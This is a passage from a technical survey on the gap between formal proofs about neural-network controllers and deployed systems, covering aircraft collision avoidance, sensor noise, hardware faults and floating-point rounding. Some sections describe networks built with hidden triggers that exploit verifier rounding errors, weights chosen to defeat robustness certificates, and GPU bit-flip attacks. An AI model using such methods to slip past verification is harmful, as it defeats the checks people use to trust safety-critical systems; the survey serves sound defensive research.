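These results concern an early prototype, and Bak and Tran did not test the table that the networks replace. A collision also matters less if it involves speeds above the system's limits. Bak and Tran tested speeds up to 1,200 feet per second, the range for which the networks had been trained. Christensen and colleagues give 600 knots, or about 1,013 feet per second, as the highest ground speed in the later ACAS X standards. The intruders in the first three cases exceed this limit, but the fourth is well below it.

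### Safety at a narrower range of speeds

Because many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's speed restricted to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. They used finer rounding steps of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The proof succeeded for the rounded system, after 3.7 million checks in about 32 minutes. When they changed the speed range to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the proof failed, and further refinement led to the collision at 964.1 feet per second.

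Narrowing an assumption is a legitimate repair if the system stays within the narrower range. This system almost never would, because a limit of 600 knots leaves only speeds from 1,000 to 1,013 feet per second. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 feet per second each could cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran point out that existing methods could extend the analysis to the time between checks.

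An earlier proof made an even narrower assumption about speed. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, proved that simplified networks inspired by ACAS X were safe, but found that looser limits on how the aircraft move could lead to unsafe encounters. In their horizontal system, one aircraft always flew at 200 feet per second and the other at 185. Their method allowed for sensor errors and delayed reactions, which Bak and Tran left out, but it took 227 hours of processor time. At the same two fixed speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger prototype safe in about a minute.

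### Why simulation missed most of them

Bak and Tran also looked for collisions by simulating random encounters, running 100 batches of 1.5 million for each altitude case. They drew speeds and directions uniformly from the full operating range. With both aircraft at the same altitude, an average of 17.07 encounters per batch ended in a collision, or about 1 in 88,000. With changing altitude, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about 1 in 21 million. A developer who ran only one batch with changing altitude would have a 93 per cent chance of seeing no collision.

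The simulations also missed collisions across wide ranges of speed. In 150 million encounters at the same altitude, no collision involved an intruder slower than 928 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 390. With changing altitude, the highest speed of the system's own aircraft in any simulated collision was 343 feet per second, compared with 964 in the search.

Simulation can still be used to estimate how often collisions would occur in real traffic, which the search cannot do. The simulated encounters have to follow the distribution of real flights, so the i.i.d. assumption is needed again. The developers of the original networks had simulated 1.5 million encounters based on such a distribution, with sensor noise, and estimated a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000. Engineers judge collision-avoidance systems by comparing this risk with the risk without the system.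 A system can reduce the overall risk and still cause some collisions that would not have happened without it, as in the second case in the table.

### Turning a closed-loop proof into an open-loop one

Most closed-loop verifiers check the system only for a limited time, often seconds. That is too short for a car's cruise control, which has to be safe however long the trip is. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) remove the time limit. They first prove which actions are safe in each state, without considering any particular network, and then use an open-loop verifier to prove that the network chooses only those actions.

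A simplified version of their cruise-control example shows how this works. A car follows another that drives at constant speed. The gap is p, the rear car approaches at speed v, and it can brake at a rate B. It needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop approaching. The controller decides every T seconds whether to brake fully or do nothing. Doing nothing uses up a distance of vT, so it is safe only if

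p > vT + v²/(2B).

With v = 10 metres per second, B = 5 metres per second squared and T = 1 second, the car needs 10 metres to brake and travels 10 metres if it waits. It can therefore wait at a gap of 25 metres, because 15 will remain, but it must brake at 18, because waiting would leave only 8. If the gap exceeds the braking distance at the start, a controller that follows this rule keeps it that way after every decision, so the cars never collide. The network must now meet an ordinary specification: for every p and v with enough room to brake, if p ≤ vT + v²/(2B), then brake.

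This specification contains v², but most verifiers accept only linear conditions, so Teuber and colleagues built an extension that handles such terms. They applied it to networks that advise aircraft to climb or descend. They proved the networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed all the unsafe regions in others.

The proof still depends on its model of the surroundings. If the car in front brakes, the formula above no longer guarantees a safe distance. Earlier analyses of aircraft encounters made a corresponding assumption, severely restricting the intruder's movements. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) relaxes it by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. The paper proves that the threatened aircraft has a winning strategy within its models. Showing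 that a particular network follows such a strategy requires a separate proof.

### The embedding gap

In these examples, the statement that people care about concerns cars or aircraft, while a verifier handles only numbers that enter and leave a network. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the embedding gap. A piece of software or a sensor first turns the situation into numbers (the embedding), the network processes them, and another piece of software turns the result into an action. A complete proof then has three steps:

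1. The network satisfies a property of numbers.
2. Any network with this property chooses a suitable action in the real situation, once combined with the software around it.
3. Any component that chooses suitable actions makes the whole system safe.

A neural network verifier carries out only the first step. The second can go wrong in simple ways. The ACAS Xu prototype gives the advice with the lowest score, but HCAS, a simplified open-source version, gives the advice with the highest. A developer who wants to rule out "clear of conflict" in the prototype can correctly require that it never has the lowest score. In HCAS, a network that always gave "clear of conflict" the highest score would meet the same requirement, yet it would always advise "clear of conflict".

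Even a two-position switch complicates verification. If the developer codes the positions as 0 and 1, the exact specification is "x = 0 or x = 1", but each "or" makes verification much slower, so developers usually allow every value from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at x = 0.5, which the switch cannot produce.

Cordeiro and colleagues knew of only one specification language, Vehicle, that tries to bridge the gap. It lets developers describe the conversions along with the property and translates the result for a verifier. But describing a conversion this way requires a formula for it. The distance between two aircraft can be calculated from their coordinates, but nobody has an exact formula for how a road, the weather and a camera produce an image.

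### Contracts between the parts

One way to deal with a camera is to verify the rest of the system and state exactly what the proof needs from the camera and its network. Under an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees a property G as long as its surroundings satisfy an assumption A. Engineers have long used such contracts for hardware and software, and they can combine contracts for individual components into one for the whole system. If the controller keeps the vehicle safe whenever A holds, and the perception network always satisfies A, then the combination is safe.

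For any component with a finite number of states, an algorithm can construct the weakest sufficient assumption A, so the developer does not have to guess it, as *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) explains. The weakest assumption excludes only behaviour that would make the system unsafe. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied this to an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet, a 24-layer network, uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to the line. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and 35 degrees of its direction.

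Păsăreanu and colleagues left the network out of their model and allowed its estimates to be arbitrarily wrong. They divided positions into left, centre and right, and headings in the same way. Their algorithm marks every state in which the aircraft has broken a limit, then works backwards to find the estimates that lead to those states. The model of the controller and the aircraft had 99 states, and the resulting assumption about the estimates had only 7. With 101 positions instead of three, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 81.5 seconds on a laptop.

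An analysis that also uses the aircraft's true position shows which errors the system can tolerate. Suppose the aircraft is right of the line and heading further right, so it has to turn left at once. It will do so if the network gives any of three estimates: the correct one ("right, heading right"), "centre, heading right" or "right, heading straight". Păsăreanu and colleagues list error rates for one version of TaxiNet, measured on 11,108 images. If errors in position and heading are independent, as in their model, the network gives the correct estimate in this situation 31 per cent of the time and one of the three acceptable estimates 74 per cent of the time. The other 26 per cent of the time, its estimate would take the aircraft off the taxiway.

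The contract therefore specifies exactly what the network has to achieve, but Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that the network achieves it. They propose enforcing the assumption during operation instead. The true position is not available then, so they derive a stricter assumption that uses only the estimates, and a monitor stops the system when the estimates violate it. The probability of a stop approaches 1 on long runs, although it rises much more slowly with a more accurate network. Stopping is usually acceptable on a taxiway but impossible in flight. The guarantee also relies on a simple model of motion in which each turn moves the aircraft by exactly one position, with no allowance for gusts of wind or slippery surfaces.

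*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automatic landing, points out that the weakest assumption ignores the actual perception component. Its alternative, the perception contract, accounts for that component. In practice, developers often state no assumption about perception at all. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) examined the assumptions behind published guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. It found few explicit assumptions about perception behind the safety guarantees, and very few about neural networks. Most of the published work treated a network as a case of some general model, such as a smooth function.

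### Writing down the conditions of use

An operational design domain (ODD) states the conditions in which a system may operate. Christensen and colleagues describe two ways to write one for ACAS Xu. The first gives a range for each input of the network, such as 0 to 56,000 feet for distance. The second, which is closer to practice in the car industry, also covers the weather, the time of day and the pilot's reaction time. They consider the two equivalent for their purpose and use the input ranges.

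The ranges let Christensen and colleagues check all 40 HCAS networks exhaustively. They ran each network on all 53,792 combinations of inputs on a fixed grid, compared its advice with the original table and stored a correction wherever the two differed. The result, which they call a safety net, takes up less than 5 megabytes and always agrees with the table on the grid. Between grid points, the system uses the nearest one. But both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second in every combination tested. Covering the full ranges in the standard would take about 1.2 billion combinations per network. Agreement with the table also doesn't show that the table prevents collisions.

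The two kinds of ODD are not equivalent for a closed-loop proof. The pilot's reaction time is not an input of the network, so a list of input ranges cannot include it. Yet Bak and Tran had to make an assumption about it, and they assumed that the aircraft obeys at once.

On roads, developers can write some conditions as precisely as the ranges for aircraft, such as limits on speed, temperature or slope, which Van Wesel and Goodloe limit to 20 per cent. Everyday terms such as "no ice" need a number before a proof can use them. In the cruise-control formula, the condition of the road determines B. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop with a coefficient of friction of 0.7, which is typical of dry asphalt, and about 204 metres with a coefficient of 0.1, as on ice. An ODD that requires a coefficient of at least 0.5 gives the proof a definite B, but the car then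 needs a way to detect whether the road meets that requirement.

Other road users are harder to specify. A developer can assume that no car ahead brakes at more than 8 metres per second squared, which is precise enough for a proof, but other drivers may brake harder. A stricter assumption, such as an empty lane, would make the proof easier but the system less useful.

The appearance of the road cannot be handled this way, because nobody can turn "daylight, no fog" into a condition P on camera images. A contract can separate the two problems, so that the proof about the controller covers friction and braking while the developer tests the perception network on images collected within the ODD. The evidence for the perception network is again an error rate, which depends on the i.i.d. assumption.

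## Sensors and hardware: failure and fidelity

Even if the road and the other drivers behave as a proof assumes, a controller gets information about them only through its sensors, and it runs on chips that can make errors. Van Wesel and Goodloe divide the assumptions about these components into two kinds. A failure assumption concerns whether a component works at all, and usually states the expected time until it breaks down. A fidelity assumption states how well a working component does its job, for example that a speed sensor is accurate to within 5 per cent.

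When a sensor stops sending data, the failure is easy to detect, and the car can slow down and stop. It is harder to detect that a sensor is reading 8 per cent low, because each reading is plausible on its own.

### A 5 per cent error inside a proof

In the cruise-control example, a car approaching another at speed v can safely wait one more second before braking only if the gap is larger than v + v²/10 metres. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network brakes whenever the gap is at most r + r²/10, where r is the speed reading. If the readings are exact, the cars never collide.

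With an error of up to 5 per cent, r can range from 0.95v to 1.05v. A reading of 10 metres per second then means a true speed between 9.52 and 10.53. At a gap of 21 metres the network may wait, because 21 is more than 10 + 10²/10 = 20. But if the true speed is 10.53, waiting leaves a gap of 10.47 metres, and the car needs 11.08 metres to stop approaching. The cars then collide, even though the theorem about the network is correct and the sensor is within its stated accuracy.

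The proof therefore has to cover every speed that fits the reading. The highest is u = r/0.95, so the network must brake whenever the gap is at most u + u²/10. This raises the limit from 20 to 21.6 metres at a reading of 10, and from 60 to 65.4 metres at a reading of 20. A network that only just met the old specification violates the new one, and its developers have to retrain it or buy a better sensor.

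A wider interval can also make a proof fail when the statement is still true. For the small network in the first section, interval propagation proves that h₁ + h₂ ≥ 0.45 for x between 0.45 and 0.55. A 5 per cent error widens the range of x to 0.4275 to 0.5775. The computed lower bound on the sum then drops to 0.4225 and the proof fails, although the sum never falls below 0.5. Splitting the range into three pieces restores the proof, but with ten noisy inputs, splitting each range into three would give 59,049 pieces.

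These calculations treat 5 per cent as a strict limit, which real sensors rarely have. If the errors follow a bell curve and 5 per cent is two standard deviations, about one reading in 22 lies outside the interval. A sensor that takes one reading per second would produce about 160 such readings an hour. With an interval of five standard deviations, fewer than one reading in a million would lie outside, but the car would have to brake at 24.5 metres instead of 21.6.

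### Noise that ends up in the weights

Noise in training data alters a learned program's weights and can affect every later output, whereas a bad sensor reading leaves an ordinary program unchanged.

Suppose a program learns to predict stopping distances from test drives by fitting the constant c in the formula c·v². The car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, so the correct value is 0.1. If the speed sensor reads 5 per cent high during the test drives, a stop from 10 metres per second looks like a stop from 10.5, and the program learns c = 10/10.5², or about 0.091. If the program is later used with an accurate sensor, it will predict 36.3 metres for a stop that takes 40. Every prediction will be about 9 per cent too short, and checking the new readings won't reveal the error because they are correct.

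If the car keeps the faulty sensor, the two errors cancel out. The sensor reads 21 instead of 20, and the program correctly predicts 40 metres. A test set recorded with the same sensor would therefore show no problem. The predictions would become wrong only when a garage replaced the sensor with an accurate one.

Collecting more data does not always remove the effect of random noise either. Random errors in the labels tend to average out, but random errors in the inputs make the learned relation too flat. If a developer fits a straight line, its slope shrinks on average by the factor

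variance of the true inputs / (variance of the true inputs + variance of the errors).

If the standard deviation is 10 for the inputs and 5 for the errors, the program learns only 100/(100 + 25), or 80 per cent, of the true slope, however many examples it gets.

### Redundancy and shared causes

Engineers usually protect a system against component failures through redundancy, installing more components than the task needs. Van Wesel and Goodloe suggest that if a system has redundant sensors, the developers of the learned part may assume that the data are reliable. They add that this protection is a best effort, limited by space, cost and computing power.

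Suppose each of three sensors has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing per hour, and the system needs two of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two in the same hour is about 3 in 100 million. Now suppose 1 per cent of each sensor's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a loss of power. The chance of losing all three is then 1 in a million per hour, more than 30 times higher, and adding a fourth sensor on the same power supply would not reduce it.

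Fog can impair all of a vehicle's cameras at once, and a check for broken cameras would not detect this because they still deliver pictures. The US road safety regulator NHTSA is investigating Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, in about 3.2 million vehicles. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that FSD relies exclusively on cameras, and that a separate program is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is too poor for them. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, this program failed to recognise the problem in time in nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. Tesla later updated the program, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. The regulator suspects that there were more such crashes than Tesla has reported.

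### A detector that loses its laser scanner

A more promising form of redundancy combines sensors that fail for different reasons. LiDAR, for example, measures distances with laser pulses and works in the dark. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) tested networks that combine LiDAR with six cameras to locate cars, pedestrians and other objects. The tests used recorded driving data with simulated sensor faults and bad weather. The table shows mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rises when a detector finds more objects and falls when it reports objects that are not there. BEVFusion-MIT is an established detector, and Grace-BEV is the modification Zhang and colleagues propose.

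| Condition | BEVFusion-MIT | With Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|
| All sensors working | 66.9 | 68.3 |
| All cameras lost | 56.2 | 63.6 |
| LiDAR reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 46.9 |
| LiDAR lost | 0.0 | 32.8 |
| Night, highest severity | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Fog, highest severity | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Snow, highest severity | 0.5 | 2.5 |

BEVFusion-MIT scored zero without LiDAR, although all six cameras were working. A network that had never used LiDAR scored 32.6 on the same data, so the camera images contained enough information to find many of the objects, but BEVFusion-MIT had learned to depend on LiDAR.

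Grace-BEV adds a camera-only path through the network. Its training also removes the LiDAR data from a quarter of the examples and the camera images from another quarter. When Zhang and colleagues left the examples without LiDAR out of training, the network scored only 5.2 after losing LiDAR. Developers can therefore train for a failure only if they anticipate it.

Combining cameras and LiDAR worked well at night, when DETR3D, a camera-only detector, scored 2.0. It did not help in heavy snow, which affects both sensors. DETR3D scored 0.0 in snow and a LiDAR-only detector scored 1.3, so neither sensor provided much useful information to combine. The snow was simulated, and real snow may differ. *Repair Before You Fuse* (2026) also notes that such tests use different simulation methods and severities, which makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

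A detection score does not show whether a car would crash. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) studied 72 kinds of disturbance to camera and LiDAR data, first on recordings and then on a full-size Volkswagen driving along a city street. Some disturbances that caused only small errors on recordings made the car leave its lane or collide, while others that caused large errors had little visible effect on the driving.

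Their fog model also shows why an interval such as ±5 per cent describes bad weather poorly. A laser return from distance d survives with probability exp(−αd), where α depends on the density of the fog. With α = 0.02 per metre, 18 per cent of returns disappear at 10 metres and 63 per cent at 50 metres. A proof would have to allow for missing measurements as well as inaccurate ones.

Accuracy can also collapse suddenly. *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) found that position estimates from one LiDAR model's data stayed accurate under light and moderate degradation. At the extreme level, the error jumped from 0.16 metres to between 4 and 7 metres, which tests under moderate conditions would not have predicted.

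### Chips that return wrong answers

Some chips return wrong results without any error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. Software developers normally assume that a chip either calculates correctly or visibly stops working, but *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports silent data corruption in Google's data centres. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) gives an example from Meta's data centres, where a faulty processor core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1³ as 0 instead of 1.

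Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips cause silent corruption because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 hardware platforms, and they consider these numbers lower bounds. The median defective processor produced one wrong output in about 1,200 hours of checking. For defective machine learning chips running training jobs, the median was one in about 1,100 hours.

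For a processor picked at random, these figures imply roughly one wrong output in 1.2 million hours, about 800 times the rate of one in a billion hours. The comparison is rough because many wrong outputs do no harm, a median doesn't reflect how bad the worst chips are, and chips for aircraft or cars may undergo stricter tests. Still, a proof about a network can't support a claim of one failure in a billion hours if the network runs on a single chip of this kind.

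Testing chips before use doesn't catch every defect. On one widely used server platform, tests before deployment found only 12 per cent of the defective machines, and the rest were found in service. Google sent a small selection of chips back to their manufacturers for analysis. Of these, 29 per cent failed tests that they had passed when new, and the manufacturers could not reproduce any fault in 36 per cent. Safety-critical systems often repeat each calculation on a second or third chip and compare the results, but this takes a lot of energy, time and hardware.

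Hardware errors during training can affect a model's final weights, just as sensor noise can. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, trained identical language models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed Amazon's checks. The errors changed the direction and size of a training step by at most about 5 per cent, but over many steps the models ended up with different weights. Most still performed about as well as those from healthy machines, but on a few machines the training error jumped suddenly, in some cases ruining the model. Ma and colleagues also cite reports from large training runs, in which Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption and Google estimated one such event every week or two.

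Like poisoned training data, hardware errors during training do not invalidate a proof about the finished network. An error during use is more serious for the proof because the chip then no longer computes the function the verifier analysed.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) found that repeating the latest training step is an effective remedy when engineers detect an error. Detecting errors is harder. The method in *TrainSDC* (2026) caught 71 per cent of the artificial faults in one language model and 63 per cent in another, with one false alarm in 1,628 steps. It caught fewer than half of the faults that changed only ten numbers.

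### Flipped bits in graphics memory

Memory errors can also corrupt a network by flipping a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Radiation sometimes causes these errors at random, and attackers can cause them deliberately. The damage depends on which bit flips. In a common 16-bit number format, flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 0.5005, while flipping the highest exponent bit changes it to 32,768.

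Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000 graphics processor (GPU). A single flipped exponent bit reduced the accuracy of the image classifier ResNet50 from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent, below the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Four other classifiers also fell to about 0.1 per cent or less. These are the worst results from 50 attempts on each network, but eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99 per cent of the accuracy on average. Flips in less significant bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attacker had to share the GPU with the victim, and the researchers found no flips on two other GPU models. A proof of local robustness does not rule out this failure, because it covers changes to the input but not to the weights.

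The main defence is error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits to repair one flipped bit in a block of data and detect two. Lin and colleagues had switched it off for their experiments. They found that it slows machine learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent, and it takes up about 6.5 per cent of the memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that NVIDIA advised customers to turn it on.

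In a later attack, *GPUThor* (2026) found 387 double flips on four GPU models and two triple flips. Error correction can detect the double flips but not repair them, and it can neither detect nor repair the triple flips. Detecting a double flip is still useful, because the system can stop instead of continuing with a wrong weight. The research computing network OSG (2026) passes on NVIDIA's recommendation to combine error correction with stricter memory isolation and with monitoring for errors.

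Error-correcting memory also does not check a chip's arithmetic, so it cannot catch a wrong result that a defective processor calculates and then stores correctly. Faulty calculations are not usually limited to one wrong bit. In the GPU faults simulated for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), single-bit changes were a minority of the bit flips.

### What reliability engineers can quantify

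Reliability engineers can estimate how often a component fails at random by observing many copies of it. If 1,000 sensors run for 1,000 hours each and ten fail, the failure rate is about one per 100,000 hours of operation. Engineers can also measure a sensor's errors at different temperatures, or count how often radiation flips bits in a type of memory.

Shared causes of failure are harder to quantify because they are rare and depend on how the designers combined the components. Each camera's failure rate doesn't show how often fog will affect all of them, because that depends on where and when people drive. Silent data corruption is measurable in principle, but Google needed a very large fleet of servers to estimate it and still has only a lower bound. Failure rates from normal use don't predict deliberate bit flips, because an attacker chooses when to act and can keep trying.

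Developers cannot tell from component failure statistics how a learned system will behave after a component fails. BEVFusion-MIT and its modified version use the same sensors and would lose their LiDAR equally often, but only the modified version can still detect objects without it. Retraining can change this behaviour, so developers have to measure it again for each new version of the network.

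## Computer arithmetic: the network that is proved and the network that runs

Even a chip with no defects computes a slightly different function from the one in a proof. Most verifiers analyze the theoretical network, a function over real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. The deployed network is the computation on hardware, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds the result of nearly every operation. A theorem about the theoretical network holds for the deployed one only if rounding never changes an answer that the theorem covers.

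Rounding can change the braking network's answer. Suppose a verifier has proved, using real-number arithmetic, that the brake stays off for every x from 0.667 to 1. At x = 0.667, h₁ = 0.334 and h₂ = 0.333, so y = −0.001. If the processor keeps only three significant digits, it rounds 2x = 1.334 to 1.33, which makes h₁ = 0.33 and y = 0.333 − 0.33 = 0.003. The output is positive, so the vehicle brakes.

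### Rounding and the order of addition

In floating-point arithmetic, a processor stores a number as a string of significant bits and a power of two. Single precision (32 bits in total) has 24 significant bits, double precision (64 bits) has 53, and half precision (16 bits) has 11. For numbers of ordinary size, rounding to the nearest representable value causes a relative error of at most about 6 in 100 million in single precision and 1 in 2,000 in half precision.

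Rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an example in double precision, where the next representable number after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. If the processor rounds 2⁵³ + 1 down to 2⁵³, then 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

Every neuron computes a sum, often with hundreds or thousands of terms. Parallel hardware splits the sum into parts, adds up each part at the same time and combines the results. The order of the additions depends on the chip, the software library and the number of inputs that the program processes together. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAO* that the order can change even between two runs on the same GPU, because the timing of the parallel parts varies. The rounding rules also differ between chips. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *HAWKEYE*,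 multiplied the same two lists of four half-precision numbers on two NVIDIA GPUs. The exact answer is about 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0.

Rounding can also break a property that is obvious from a function's formula. In exact arithmetic, the activation function SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that in single precision it can decrease, from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. They exhaustively tested 57 such properties of common activation functions and found that 13 did not hold.

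### Errors inside the verifier

Verifiers also round their calculations. If a verifier calculates a lower bound of 0.00000001 for an output that can be as low as −0.00000001, it will wrongly report a proof that the output is always positive, even if the network itself runs in exact arithmetic. Some verifiers prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, but many complete verifiers pass the problem to a general-purpose optimisation program that does not.

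In 2021, Zombori and colleagues exploited such numerical errors in a complete verifier's optimisation program to build networks with a hidden trigger that the verifier missed. Szász and colleagues later tried the same attack on other tools. MIPVerify, MN-BaB and RefinePoly, which all rely on optimisation, missed the trigger, while DeepPoly and DeepZ, which only propagate bounds, found it.

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) exposes such errors with planted counterexamples, as the verification competition does. It contains 26 networks trained to give wrong answers at 206 chosen inputs and correct, stable answers almost everywhere else, so that the usual attacks would miss the wrong ones. It revealed bugs in the well-known verifiers α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou.

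A developer can remove rounding from the verifier by calculating with exact fractions. The proof is then correct for the theoretical network, but the deployed network still rounds.

### One network, five implementations

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) demonstrated the consequences with widely used software. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 and proved local robustness with MIPVerify. They then ran the networks using five implementations of the same layers, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

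For each dataset, they took 32 test images that MIPVerify had proved robust. They darkened each image until the verifier only just accepted it as robust, then looked for a nearby image that the running network classified differently. They found such an image, contradicting the proof, for 82 of the 320 combinations of image and implementation. The implementation made a large difference. On CIFAR-10, the search succeeded for 25 of the 32 images with a fast method that has relatively large rounding errors, and for 6 with another GPU method.

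CROWN, an incomplete verifier with looser bounds, was harder to contradict. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the darkened ones, so it produced no false results for the darkened images. But when Jia and Rinard could also choose the network's weights, they found false robustness results from CROWN for all five implementations.

Jia and Rinard argue that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee robustness, because the numerical error can be much larger for some networks, and an adversary can construct such a network on purpose. Their criticism still applies to most of the field. According to Murray, α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum all assume that the network runs in real arithmetic. The proofs that α,β-CROWN produced in the 2026 competition therefore do not cover the networks as they run on a computer.

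### What interval bounds guarantee

Some verifiers handle rounding carefully, but only to ensure that their bounds enclose the theoretical output. Szász and colleagues asked whether these bounds also enclose the output of the deployed network. The earlier sum shows why they may not. If a verifier adds 2⁵³, −2⁵³ and 1 in that order, no rounding occurs, and it proves that the result is exactly 1. Hardware that adds 2⁵³ and 1 first can return 0. If the verifier had used the hardware's order, it would have placed 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the final result between 0 and 2.

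Szász and colleagues prove several general statements about sums:

- Interval bounds with careful rounding always contain the exact result, whatever order the verifier uses.
- If the hardware always adds in one known order and the verifier uses that order, the bounds also contain the computed result.
- If the hardware may use any order, there are inputs and an order of calculation for which the verifier's bounds miss a possible result.
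- Adding the numbers from largest to smallest, or by decreasing absolute value, does not always produce the lowest possible result, so a verifier can't rely on either order.

These results also apply to the more refined bounds of DeepPoly, CROWN and DeepZ, because for a plain sum of constants those methods reduce to interval arithmetic or something close to it. A verifier could cover every order of addition if it knew which orders give the lowest and highest results. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding those two orders is NP-hard in general.

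They then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on versions of an MNIST network that they had altered so that its behaviour depended on the computer's arithmetic. One version labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in double precision and 0.11 per cent in single precision. Another, run on a GPU, was 98.11 per cent accurate when it received ten images at a time and 0.11 per cent when it received one.

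Each verifier examined 100 images and passed only if it certified none of them, because the altered network could misclassify them on some computer. All ten configurations missed the change caused by precision and the most difficult change caused by the order of addition. On an easier version, DeepPoly, DeepZ and two related tools passed while the others failed. Szász and colleagues attribute these successes to luck, because the methods don't guarantee them.

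The most difficult version is the weakest part of this evidence. It never misbehaved in the eight environments where the researchers ran it, so the verifiers' claims were correct for all eight. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier should still reject it, because nobody can list every order of operations that a complex system might use. The precision result does not depend on this argument, since single and double precision are both common and the network's accuracy collapsed in one of them.

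### Whether a cautious certificate absorbs the rounding

The Lipschitz certificate usually underestimates robustness. Murray investigated whether the underestimate is large enough to cover rounding errors. He used a certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified and that calculates with exact fractions, so any false certificate would have to come from rounding in the network.

He first looked for false certificates at any radius and found them for all three networks he examined, stopping at 30 for each. But the radii were between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. When he ran the networks in half precision, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

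Next he tested the certificates that a user would rely on, with Euclidean radii of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.141 for CIFAR-10. For every certified test image, he searched within the radius for an image that the network, running in single precision, classified differently, and he found none. Rounding errors can refute a certificate only if they exceed the amount by which the image passed the check plus the amount by which the check overestimates the danger. In normally trained networks, the errors are tiny and most images pass by a wide margin.

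But the certifier never checks that the rounding errors are tiny, and an adversary who chooses the weights can make them large. Murray altered the three networks so that their rounding errors grew by a factor of about a million, while the certifier's calculation stayed the same. The altered MNIST network still labelled 98.33 per cent of the test images correctly, down from 98.40 per cent. This network, mentioned earlier, has certificates for 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray refuted 24 of these certificates (0.25 per cent), along with 204 (2.5 per cent) for Fashion MNIST and 370 (7.9 per cent) for CIFAR-10. His search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

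### A bound on the deviation

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot solve this problem. Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed network has no Lipschitz constant. Murray's repair keeps the constant L of the theoretical network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. The new check certifies an input x for a radius ε if, for every competing class,

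computed margin at x − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at every other input within the radius. The real margin at x is at most E₁ below the computed one. Moving from x to another input x′ within the radius lowers the real margin by at most L · ε. The computed margin at x′ is at most E₂ below the real one. So if the computed margin at x is greater than E₁ + L · ε + E₂, the computed margin at x′ is positive, and the deployed network gives x′ the same class as x.

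In the earlier example, the margin was 0.9, L was 2 and the radius was 0.3, which leaves 0.3 to spare. If E₁ and E₂ are 0.05 each, 0.2 remains and the check succeeds, but if they are 0.2 each, it fails.

The certifier calculates the error bounds layer by layer. Let D be the largest possible difference between the real and computed outputs of a layer. Then

D after the layer = α · D before the layer + β.

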